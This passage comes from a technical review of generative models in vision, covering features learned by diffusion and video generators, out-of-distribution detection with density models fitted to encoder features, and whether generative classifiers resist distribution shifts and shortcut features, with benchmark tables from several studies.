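Training for 80 epochs with REPA produces better images than training for 1,400 epochs without it. If ordinary diffusion training quickly learned equally useful features, borrowing them from a pretrained encoder would help much less. However, the encoder had its own training images and training time, so part of the gain comes from extra data. The differences also shrink with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the class label during generation. With guidance, the best FIDs are 2.15 for SiT-XL, 1.42 with REPA and 1.92 for SVG.

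Encoder features discard colour and fine detail, so SVG adds a small second encoder to capture what DINOv3 leaves out. Attaching its output to the DINOv3 features improved reconstructions but worsened the guided FID from 6.12 to 9.03. Rescaling the new features to match the statistics of the DINOv3 features brought the FID back to 6.11. ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 82%, so in this case one set of features could serve both recognition and generation.

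Plocher, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?*, compared four targets for the same kind of generator, which fills in a 16-by-16 grid of patches a few at a time. They trained it on ImageNet for 200 epochs with each target. The reconstruction error is measured by encoding and decoding real images, without generating new ones.

| What the model generates | Reconstruction error (LPIPS) | FID | Best FID with guidance |
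|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | none | 43.60 | 8.70 |
| VAE codes | 0.14 | 15.98 | 3.19 |
| Masked-autoencoder features | 0.11 | 28.00 | 12.69 |
| DINOv2 features | 0.255 | 6.43 | 6.43 |

Masked-autoencoder features preserve images best, but they are much harder to generate than DINOv2's. Both have 768 numbers per patch, so size doesn't explain the difference. The comparison somewhat favours DINOv2, because Plocher and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for its features. The masked-autoencoder FIDs also seem to come from 10,000 generated images instead of 50,000, which tends to raise FID, but not by enough to explain the difference.

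DINOv2 isn't the clear winner either. Guidance doesn't help it, so VAE codes end up with the best FID. DINOv2's images are sharp but cover less of the variety in the data. Its recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, is 0.301, compared with 0.606 for VAE codes without guidance. Two animals in one picture also sometimes merge into a single body.

The advantage of DINO features over reconstruction-based ones also depends on the task. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) tested whether the change in features between two coloured grids identifies the rule that turns one into the other. With 794 possible rules, accuracy was 87.2% for DINOv3, 86.9% for a masked autoencoder and 38.3% for an untrained network.

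A generator can also train an encoder from scratch. Ukita and Okita (2025) did this in *High-Performance Self-Supervised Learning by Joint Training of Flow Matching*, using motion data from wearable sensors. Their encoder summarises each recording in one vector, which helps the generator recreate the recording. They withhold the vector half the time so that the generator doesn't rely on it too much. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder recognised activities in one dataset with an F1 score of 0.917, compared with 0.869 for a DINO-style encoder and 0.754 for the previous best method. On another dataset, the lead over the DINO-style encoder was only about 0.01.

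### Large image and video generators

King and colleagues make the strongest case for frozen generative features. They first compared how Veo 3 and other networks group the same 1,024 videos. For each video, they found the ten nearest neighbours by each video generator's features and the ten nearest by a language model's features of the captions, then measured the overlap between the two lists. Unrelated features would overlap by about 1%. Veo 3 agreed with the captions more than Wan 2.2, an open video generator, did, and both agreed more than WALT, an earlier diffusion model. Veo 3 also agreed with DINOv2 more than Wan 2.2 did.

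They then trained small attention-based classifiers on the frozen features to recognise actions in Something-Something V2, where a model must, for example, distinguish pouring something from pretending to pour it.

| Frozen model | How it learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WALT, video version | Diffusion | 59.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Restoring masked video | 65.6% |
| 4DS | Restoring masked video | 68.2% |
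| V-JEPA | Predicting masked features | 72.2% |
| Veo 3 | Diffusion | 71.3%, or 72.6% with augmentation |

Veo 3 is about as good as the best alternative here. Its features also gave a lower error than 4DS in estimating depth (0.075 compared with 0.084) and almost the same error as DINOv2 in estimating camera movement (1.10 compared with 1.08).

The results for captions are more mixed. A small language model given Veo 3's features described the actions in Something-Something V2 videos better than one given features from SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with their captions. But on photographs from COCO, the model with Veo 3's features scored 54.9 on a measure of agreement with human captions, while the one with SigLIP's scored 118.5. Training on several noise levels and doubling the resolution raised the Veo 3 score to 102.0, so much of the gap came from how the researchers extracted the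 features.

King and colleagues conclude that training purely for video generation, at sufficient scale, gives a model general-purpose features. But generators like Veo 3 learn from videos paired with text describing each clip. Although training doesn't directly push their features towards those of a language model, the text is a form of supervision that DINOv2 and V-JEPA don't have, and the study includes no large generator trained without it. Google doesn't disclose Veo 3's size, and the three generators also differ in data and design, so we can't attribute Veo 3's lead to scale alone.

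Large image generators are similarly strong at correspondence once a problem with their raw features is fixed. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a few channels in models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux have very large values in every patch. These channels help the model draw fine detail, but they dominate any measure of similarity.

Suppose one channel has the value 100 in patches A and B and 200 in patch C. In each patch, the remaining channels form a vector of norm 10. B's remaining channels have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with A's, and C's have a similarity of 0. Over all channels, the cosine similarity with A is 0.993 for B and 0.994 for C, so C ranks as the closer match. Removing the large channel makes B the closer match.

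Without any training, Gan and colleagues use the model's own normalisation layers to shrink the large channels, then add their spatial patterns back at a normal scale. On SPair-71k, a set of image pairs with matching points, this raised PCK from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 53.9% for DINOv2. The DDT models that Ji and colleagues trained on ImageNet reached at most 39.9% on the same benchmark, although at low resolution and without this correction. In segmentation on ADE20K, the corrected features scored 54.9 mIoU and DINOv2 scored 47.7. Correspondence is the cleaner test because it needs no trained head, whereas the methods in the segmentation comparison differ in what they train on top of the features.

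### Adapting a generator to perception

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) continued training Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, instead of freezing it. They added a small proportion of vision tasks to its usual training data, with every answer drawn as an image. To segment a skateboard, for instance, the model paints it yellow, and a program then extracts the yellow pixels. They call the result Vision Banana and compare it mostly with systems that also didn't train on the benchmarks' own data. One exception is Lotus-2, which trained on one of the four datasets behind the surface-direction averages below.

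| Task | Vision Banana | Best comparable system |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel in street scenes (mIoU) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Finding an object from a description (overlap) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Depth (share of pixels within 25% of the truth) | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) |
| Surface direction (average error in degrees) | 18.9 | 19.6 (Lotus-2) |

These are excellent results for a general model against specialists, and people rated Vision Banana's generated images about as highly as the original model's. Specialists trained on a benchmark's own data can still do better, such as one that reaches 84.2 on the street scenes. Vision Banana did poorly on one set of driving scenes, where its depth score was 0.643 and another system's was 0.840.

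Gabeur and colleagues argue that such light tuning could only have brought out knowledge the generator already had. That is plausible, especially since the model works on real photographs even though all its depth training data came from computer simulations. But tuning can change features as well as expose them, and the segmentation labels came from other in-house models. Applying the same tuning to a network without generative pretraining would show how much the pretraining contributes. The result is evidence that image generation is a good starting point for learning perception, but it doesn't show that a detector could extract the same knowledge from the frozen model.

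### Good probes and good detection

None of these studies tests OOD detection. The closest test is a segmentation benchmark in which most requests name an object that isn't in the picture. Gabeur and colleagues had not tuned Vision Banana to return an empty answer, so they used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to reject those requests first.

Probe accuracy is also an uncertain guide to detection. A linear probe uses labels to learn which features to rely on, and Ji and colleagues' probe also rescales every feature first. A detector that has only familiar images must use the features' distances or densities as they are. At similar noise levels, DDT-L's features gave 59.6% accuracy with a linear probe but only 31.1% when each image took its class from its nearest neighbours. A nearest-neighbour detector would depend on those same distances. Detection can also succeed without good object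 features, as it did when the linear white-noise test separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers.

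## Does modelling the inputs work on learned features instead of pixels?

A density model of pixels responds mostly to texture and smoothness. One way round this is to train the density model on features learned by a separate network, the encoder. Ding and colleagues and Järve and colleagues both tried this in 2025 with diffusion models. Their detectors don't show the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and with a suitable encoder they match the best classifier-based scores. But changing the encoder often affects the results more than changing the density model does.

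### From images to a feature density

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze a pretrained encoder, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Pass the familiar training images through it and store the feature vector h of each.
3. Fit a density model p(h) to those vectors alone.
4. Compute log p(h) for each new image and reject the image if the value falls below a threshold.

Ding and colleagues call their version a representation diffusion model (RDM). It usually works on vectors of 768 numbers, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Training takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card, which can then compute 1,500 likelihoods per second.

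The encoder changes which properties of an image affect its likelihood. In the earlier example with one value for content and 3,071 for detail, an encoder that kept only the content value would raise the AUROC from 0.59 to almost 1. But it would also make an image with ordinary content and very strange detail look familiar.

The gain on real images can be just as large. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the 512 features of a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Its likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.933, whereas diffusion likelihoods on pixels had scored 0.064 and 0.091 on the same pair.

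### Feature density against other scores on ImageNet

Ding and colleagues used the 1,000-class version of ImageNet as the familiar data and four unfamiliar sets: OpenImage-O (varied photographs), Textures, iNaturalist (plants) and the near-OOD set ImageNet-O. With a vision transformer (ViT) that had learned from labelled images as the encoder, the averages were:

| Score | Needs labels or classifier outputs | AUROC | FPR95 |
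|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Yes | 0.894 | 41.7% |
| Energy | Yes | 0.949 | 22.4% |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 0.960 | 19.5% |
| ViM | Yes | 0.962 | 18.1% |
| RDM with predicted class | Yes | 0.964 | 17.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | No | 0.925 | 39.2% |
| RDM | No | 0.952 | 22.8% |

The version with labels gives the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class c and scores the image by p(h|c). Its lead over ViM is only about 0.001. Errors in the test sets, such as the familiar objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in "unfamiliar" images, could easily produce a difference of that size. The plain RDM needs no labels itself, but its encoder was trained with them.

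The density model did less well on five other supervised encoders:

| Encoder | MSP | Nearest neighbour | ViM | RDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.876 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.916 |
| DeiT | 0.795 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.829 |
| RepVGG | 0.781 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.820 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.780 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.832 |
| BiT | 0.773 | 0.852 | 0.909 | 0.817 |

On every encoder, the RDM does better than the MSP but worse than the nearest-neighbour score. Ding and colleagues suggest that the last three encoders, convolutional networks with at least 2,048 features, need a more expressive density model. That can't explain the result for DeiT, which has the same architecture and number of features (768) as the ViT. A difference in training data might explain it. Ding and colleagues list ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, for both encoders, but the standard DeiT was trained only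 on the 1,000-class version.

### The same detector on different encoders

Ding and colleagues also tested three encoders that had learned without labels:

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Nearest neighbour | RDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| DINO | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 0.931 | 0.932 |

The masked autoencoder and DINO are the fairer comparison because they share an architecture, number of features and set of training images. DINOv2 learned from over 100 times as many images, so its lead over DINO may come from the data. The masked autoencoder learned to fill in hidden parts of an image, whereas DINO learned to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. The RDM's AUROC is 0.23 higher on DINO's features than on the masked autoencoder's, while switching detectors on any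 one of these encoders changes the average AUROC by less than 0.03. The training objective is the most obvious cause of the gap, though the two training recipes also differ in other ways, such as how they alter the images.

The masked autoencoder's failure depends on the kind of outlier. With its features, the RDM scored 0.891 on Textures but 0.414 on iNaturalist, so it tended to rate the unfamiliar plants as more familiar than ImageNet's own photographs. This suggests that the features reflect surface appearance more strongly than the kind of object. They still contain information about objects, since a linear probe trained with labels can recover the class from such features fairly well.

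Performance on medical images also depends on the encoder. Ding and colleagues tested microscope images of tissue, treating healthy tissue as familiar and tumours as unfamiliar. The RDM's AUROC was 0.894 with Uni, a large encoder trained on tissue images; 0.815 with a smaller tissue encoder; and 0.613 with DINO, trained on everyday photographs. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC was within 0.04 of the RDM's with each encoder. Even with Uni, a threshold that accepts 95% of healthy images would also accept 45% of tumour images.

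### Does a better density model detect better?

Järve and colleagues tested feature densities on the OpenOOD benchmark, using a ResNet-18 classifier trained on each familiar dataset. They compared their diffusion model with six established scores and a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Familiar data | Outliers | Best established score | Diffusion likelihood | Simple Gaussian |
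|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.906 | 0.873 | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.811 | 0.762 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.829 | 0.794 | 0.672 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.837 | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.939 | 0.638 | 0.772 |

On CIFAR-10 the diffusion likelihood is competitive, especially since the best established score differs from row to row and nobody could have known in advance which to pick. On ImageNet-200 its performance on near-OOD images is close to chance, and a Gaussian fitted in under a minute beats a diffusion model that took 19 hours to train. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes. The number of classes can't be the whole problem, because the RDM of Ding and colleagues reached 0.832 on ResNet-50d features with 1,000 classes, though against mostly easier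 outliers.

A stronger encoder can make even a single Gaussian work well on the near-OOD task. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used the same familiar classes and the same two near-OOD sets, but took features from DINOv3. They fitted one Gaussian to all the familiar features, this time including correlations, and compared it with a diffusion-based detector called ReSCOPED. At each point h, ReSCOPED computes

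T(h) = ‖s(h)‖² / κ(h)

where s is the gradient of the log-density and κ measures how sharply the log-density curves downwards. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, T(h) is ‖h‖²/d, which is close to 1 for typical samples. The detector rejects images whose T is unusual for familiar data, whether high or low.

| DINOv3 encoder | Gaussian | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
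| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 |

With the small encoder, the Gaussian does about as well as the one Järve and colleagues fitted to ResNet-18 features, and with the large encoder it beats all the classifier-based scores in their comparison. The two detectors' results also become more similar, and Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. But they tested only two, so others might still do better or worse on the same features.

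A closer fit to the familiar data can make detection worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and unfamiliar ones follow N(2, 1). The exact density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it also rejects inputs far below zero, which are very rarely unfamiliar. A model N(μ, 1) with μ far below zero fits the familiar data badly, but it scores larger inputs as less familiar and so reaches 0.921, the best possible value.

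Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real features. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class using ResNet-50 features, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. This made the fit worse but steadily improved detection. Ding and colleagues report the opposite for diffusion models on DINOv2 features: models with better likelihoods (lower BPD) detected outliers better. The results are compatible because Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of one kind of model, while Li and colleagues changed how much weight each feature direction gets. A better likelihood is therefore not a safe way to choose between different kinds of density model.

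### What the encoder leaves out

Different encoders miss different kinds of outlier. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, Bhuyan (2026) fitted diffusion densities to CIFAR-10 features from the encoders DINOv2, ResNet-50 and CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. The outliers included CIFAR-10 photographs damaged with blur, noise and other distortions.

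| Encoder and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, diffusion density | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| CLIP, nearest neighbour | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2, diffusion density | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50, diffusion density | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |

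With the diffusion density, DINOv2 is best at detecting new classes but barely detects damaged images, while ResNet-50 shows the opposite pattern. Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's weakness to its features hardly changing when an image is damaged. That can't be the full explanation, because the nearest-neighbour score reaches 0.867 on the same features. Some information about the damage must remain in the features without much affecting the density model's score. The nearest-neighbour score also wins seven of the nine comparisons.

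Bhuyan's remedy combines the encoders. It converts each encoder's likelihood into a rank among familiar images and uses the most suspicious rank. The combination scores at least 0.94 on all three sets in the table. But when CIFAR-100 is the familiar data, it scores 0.806 against SVHN, compared with 0.903 for CLIP alone, because the weaker encoders add false alarms.

These detectors are generative only in the sense that they model p(h) and could generate new feature vectors. They don't model images, so two images with the same features get the same score, however different they look. If an encoder gives dogs the same features as cats, as the three-class network of Li and colleagues almost did, no density model of those features can separate them. The Mahalanobis score is also based on a Gaussian density of features, so a diffusion model differs from it mainly in flexibility. The good results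 are evidence for using density to score features, but with most of these encoders they provide little evidence about whether generative training is a good way to learn features.

Language is an exception, because the encoder can itself be a generative model. Barkley and colleagues used features from Qwen3, a model trained to predict the next piece of text, by averaging its internal vectors over each input. On CLINC150, where the outliers are requests with an unfamiliar purpose, a single Gaussian scored 0.903 with features from the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.791 with features from BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words. On a set that contrasts film reviews with other text, the scores were 0.951 with Qwen3 and 0.965 with BERT. The models differ in size, age and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, but it shows that features from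 a generative model can work well for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Had the encoder already seen the unfamiliar classes?

An input can differ from the detector's training data but resemble the encoder's pretraining data. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) calls such inputs PT-OOD ("pre-trained OOD") and warns that they become more common as pretraining datasets grow.

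ImageNet-O is a likely example. Its pictures come from the full ImageNet collection, outside the usual 1,000 classes, so an encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21K has probably learned the labels of many images the detector should reject. The RDM scored 0.914 on this set with the supervised ViT but 0.798 with DINO, which learned only from the familiar images. The tumour test has a similar problem, because the smaller tissue encoder learned partly from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of cancer samples.

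A detector with such an encoder can still be useful, since people who need a detector can often use a broadly pretrained encoder too. But these tests don't measure how well it would detect inputs that were also new to the encoder.

Seeing the unfamiliar classes during pretraining isn't enough to make an encoder good at detecting them. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave the strongest detectors, while CLIP pretraining gave significantly worse results with Mahalanobis-based scores, even at similar ImageNet accuracy. Yet CLIP's huge collection of web images probably contains most of the unfamiliar objects too. What the encoder learned to do with its images also seems to matter.

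Some near-OOD images remain hard for every method. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a set of 655 outliers drawn from ImageNet's own validation images, so a detector can't rely on differences between image collections. The best of 21 detectors, Maha++, had an FPR95 of 65.0% on this set. It was also the best on ImageNet-O, where its FPR95 was 18.0%. Maha++ is a version of the Mahalanobis score that first rescales the feature vectors to the same length.

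### Brain recordings

Detectors don't always work better on learned features than on the raw input. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Using recordings from more than 2,300 people, they trained a classifier to label two-second segments as normal or abnormal, and a continuous normalizing flow to model the raw signals. They then altered the test recordings to imitate mistakes such as using the wrong sampling rate or connecting the electrodes in the wrong order.

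The table gives AUROCs for the strongest version of each alteration. The Mahalanobis score uses the classifier's features, while the scores in the last two columns use the flow. SITN is the earlier test of whether an input maps to plausible noise.

| Alteration | MSP | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the sampling rate | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.989 |
| Electrodes in random order | 0.526 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.942 |
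| Different reference electrodes | 0.752 | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.996 |
| Slow waves removed | 0.446 | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.872 |
| Fast waves removed | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.990 |

The likelihood paradox appears here too. Doubling the sampling rate or removing fast waves makes the signal smoother, which raises its likelihood, and flat recordings get the highest likelihoods. SITN uses the same flow but avoids the problem, so the flow had learned enough to detect these alterations even though some altered recordings got higher likelihoods than unaltered ones.

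The classifier's features probably do poorly because they don't need to describe the sampling rate or filtering to tell normal from abnormal recordings. The alterations change the signal but not its class, whereas most image benchmarks test for new classes, where good features help most. The study doesn't test a density model on features from a self-supervised EEG encoder, so it can't show that raw signals are better than every kind of feature. Bomatter also helped develop SITN, which could bias the comparison, although the margins are large.

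Bomatter and Gouk also tested whether rejecting suspicious segments makes the classifier more reliable. They used unaltered recordings alone and a mixture in which half had twice the expected sampling rate.

| Segments rejected by | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, mixture | Share of mixture accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither score | 80.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| SITN | 80.8% | 80.7% | 49.5% |
| MSP | 83.8% | 69.3% | 89.2% |
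| Either score | 84.1% | 84.1% | 43.7% |

SITN rejected about half of the mixture and restored the classifier's usual accuracy, but it hardly helped on unaltered recordings. The MSP helped on unaltered recordings because it found familiar segments that were hard to classify, but it missed most of the altered segments.

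## Do classifiers built from generative models cope better with shifted inputs?

A detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs and reject them, but labelling them correctly is a different task. Ideally, a classifier would still give the right label when its inputs change, for example when a dog is photographed at night. Generative classifiers, which learn p(x|y) for each class, are one candidate.

### Classifying by Bayes' rule

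A generative classifier computes

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_k p(x|k) p(k)

Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, and that a photograph has a log-likelihood of −7,400 nats as a cat and −7,403 as a dog. The probability of "cat" is then 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%. If blurring the photograph raises both log-likelihoods by 500 nats, a density threshold would treat the blurred version as far more familiar, but the probability of "cat" would still be 95%, because both likelihoods grow by the same factor, which cancels. The likelihood paradox therefore needn't make a classifier less accurate, and an accurate classifier may still be bad at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

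Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, apply the rule to diffusion models, with the denoising error in place of the likelihood:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. For each class, give the network the noisy image and the class label or a caption, and have it estimate the noise.
3. Repeat this for many noise samples and average the squared errors for each class.
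4. Choose the class with the lowest average error.

The classifier uses the same noise samples for every class, because the error varies much more between samples than between classes. It also weights all noise levels equally, since other weights lowered accuracy, which means the score is not quite the ELBO.

With DiT, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, the method reached 79.1% accuracy. But it is slow, because the network must run many times for every class, while an ordinary classifier runs once per image. For photographs of pets, the method tries each breed 25 times, keeps the best five and tries those 225 more times, which takes 18 seconds per image on one graphics card. With Stable Diffusion and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it takes about 1,000 seconds per image.

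An autoregressive model needs less computation than a diffusion classifier because it takes the class label as its first input and gives the log-likelihood of the whole image in one pass per class. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) uses RandAR, which can predict the patches of an image in any order. Averaging over 20 random orders instead of using one raised its ImageNet accuracy from 67.0% to 76.9%. The method is up to 25 times faster than a diffusion classifier.

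### Fewer examples or lower final error

The standard comparison of generative and discriminative classifiers concerns familiar inputs. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. Both separate the classes with a linear boundary. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best linear boundary, so naive Bayes can't have a lower error.

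However, naive Bayes may reach its own final error with far fewer training examples. It only has to estimate how often each feature occurs in each class, and with n features, the number of examples needed to get all the estimates right grows in proportion to log n. For logistic regression, the corresponding bound grows in proportion to n. Going from 100 features to 10,000 doubles log n but multiplies n by 100. For naive Bayes to reach its final error this quickly, a fair share of the features must carry information about the class and not depend too strongly on one another.

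On most of 15 small datasets, naive Bayes did better at first, but logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. Xue and Titterington used further experiments and simulations to question how reliable this pattern is in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*. Naive Bayes's early advantage also depends on its assumption that features are independent within each class. Ng and Jordan point out that a Gaussian classifier that estimates every correlation between features can't learn much faster than logistic regression.

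Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers trained from scratch on nine text datasets. With one layer, only the discriminative model improved much with more data. With six layers, a text diffusion model did better on small training sets, and the discriminative model overtook it on larger ones. With twelve layers, both the diffusion and the autoregressive model beat the discriminative model on small training sets. On the full datasets, the best twelve-layer model was trained to fill in masked words, including the label, so it was neither fully generative nor purely discriminative.

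### Models that barely use the label

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* whether a generative classifier could also reject altered inputs. They trained Glow with a separate Gaussian for each class in its latent space. The label saves only a few bits per image, so likelihood training does little to make the model use it, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 56.8%. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the fit from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension.

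Even the more accurate models didn't treat a wrongly labelled photograph as unusual. With ten classes, a log-likelihood about 14 nats higher than every other class's is enough for 99.999% confidence in a label. (The paper gives 6, which is the figure in base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods vary far more than that from one photograph to the next, so replacing the right label with the wrong one barely changes how typical the photograph and label seem together.

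Fetaya and colleagues found a more serious failure when they mixed pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On CIFAR-10, the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the real images, and all of them passed a threshold that rejects about a fifth of real test images. On MNIST, only 0.5% of pairs had every blend pass.

To explain the difference, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of the digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier was still 98% accurate, but it again assigned blended images as high a likelihood as real ones. They conclude that variation not explained by the class causes the problem. Photographs of cats differ in pose and background, while the class almost determines what a plain MNIST digit looks like.

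The same models were vulnerable to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. One attack, which moves along the line between two real images, succeeded undetected every time on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST. Fetaya and colleagues also prove that even a nearly perfect generative model can't guarantee detection, because in high dimensions a tiny region can lie close to many inputs. In 3,072 dimensions, for instance, increasing the radius of a ball by 1% multiplies its volume by about 2 × 10¹³. A model can therefore misclassify inputs with high confidence in a region that holds almost no probability, even though about half of the data lie within a small step of it.

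These results come from flows and a supporting test on PixelCNN++. The later classifiers use the label much better, probably in part because they work on compressed images, which lack much of the fine detail that dominates pixel likelihoods.

### Avoiding shortcuts

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, give the strongest evidence that generative classifiers cope better with shifts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They used five benchmarks:

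- Waterbirds has land and water birds on backgrounds that usually match the kind of bird.
- CelebA asks whether a person is blond, and very few of the blond people are men.
- Camelyon has tissue images from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing.
- FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of particular groups of people act as shortcuts.

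They trained diffusion models for the images and an autoregressive model for the text. The discriminative baselines were an ordinary classifier and three methods designed to resist shortcuts. They did not use the shifted data to choose settings. "Shifted" accuracy in the table means accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon and accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy for the other datasets. Each baseline figure is the best result from the four discriminative methods.

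| Benchmark | Familiar, best baseline | Familiar, generative | Shifted, best baseline | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 94.1% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 52.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier scores higher on all five shifts and on familiar data in three cases, but the margins vary widely. Its lead on CelebA is only half a point, and on CivilComments it gains three points under shift but loses almost eleven on familiar comments.

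Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to a learning signal that doesn't fade. For a discriminative model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the right class's logit has size 1 − p(y|x). If the background alone lets a two-class network reach 99% confidence, that size falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.01, and further training teaches the network little about the bird. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so its gradient persists. On CivilComments, the gradients on comments where the shortcut works quickly vanished for the discriminative model and rose slightly for the generative one.

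Another experiment separates learning about inputs from classifying with a generative model. The same autoregressive network learned from CivilComments with three objectives:

| Objective | Familiar | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning p(x) as well made no difference, so in this case modelling the inputs helped only when the label also came from that model.

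The diffusion models were much larger than the image baselines, but making the baselines larger didn't improve their results. The image compressor is a more plausible confounder, because it had been trained on other images. Replacing it with simple linear compression lowered the Waterbirds result from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above the baselines, and raised the Camelyon result to 93.8%.

### When the advantage should disappear

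Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied a simple case with two classes, labelled −1 and 1. A core feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A shortcut feature has the same sign as the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand other features are pure noise. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance.

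Because the features are independent within each class, LDA with unlimited data weights each one by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance. If the shortcut takes the values −1 and 1, its weight is 1.6/0.36, or 4.4. The core feature's weight is 2/σ²:

- With σ = 0.15, the core feature's weight is 89, so the shortcut has only 5% as much influence.
- With σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight is 5.6, so the shortcut has 80% as much.

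LDA therefore relies most on whichever feature is most consistent within a class. In the experiments with σ = 0.15, it learned to ignore the shortcut almost entirely from as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. Logistic regression also did better on both when the noise features were weak, because it had little to overfit. So we should expect no advantage from a generative classifier when the shortcut is about as consistent as the real feature, or when overfitting isn't a problem.

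### Later tests

Sudakov and colleagues reran three of the benchmarks and trained vision transformers as the discriminative baselines. The table shows the accuracy of their smaller models on shifted inputs, alongside that of the ordinary ResNet classifier from Li, Kumar and Pathak.

| Benchmark | Vision transformer | DiT | RandAR | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 58.1% | 58.6% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
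| CelebA | 34.2% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 50.5% |
| FMoW | 13.7% | 28.1% | 27.6% | 27.5% |

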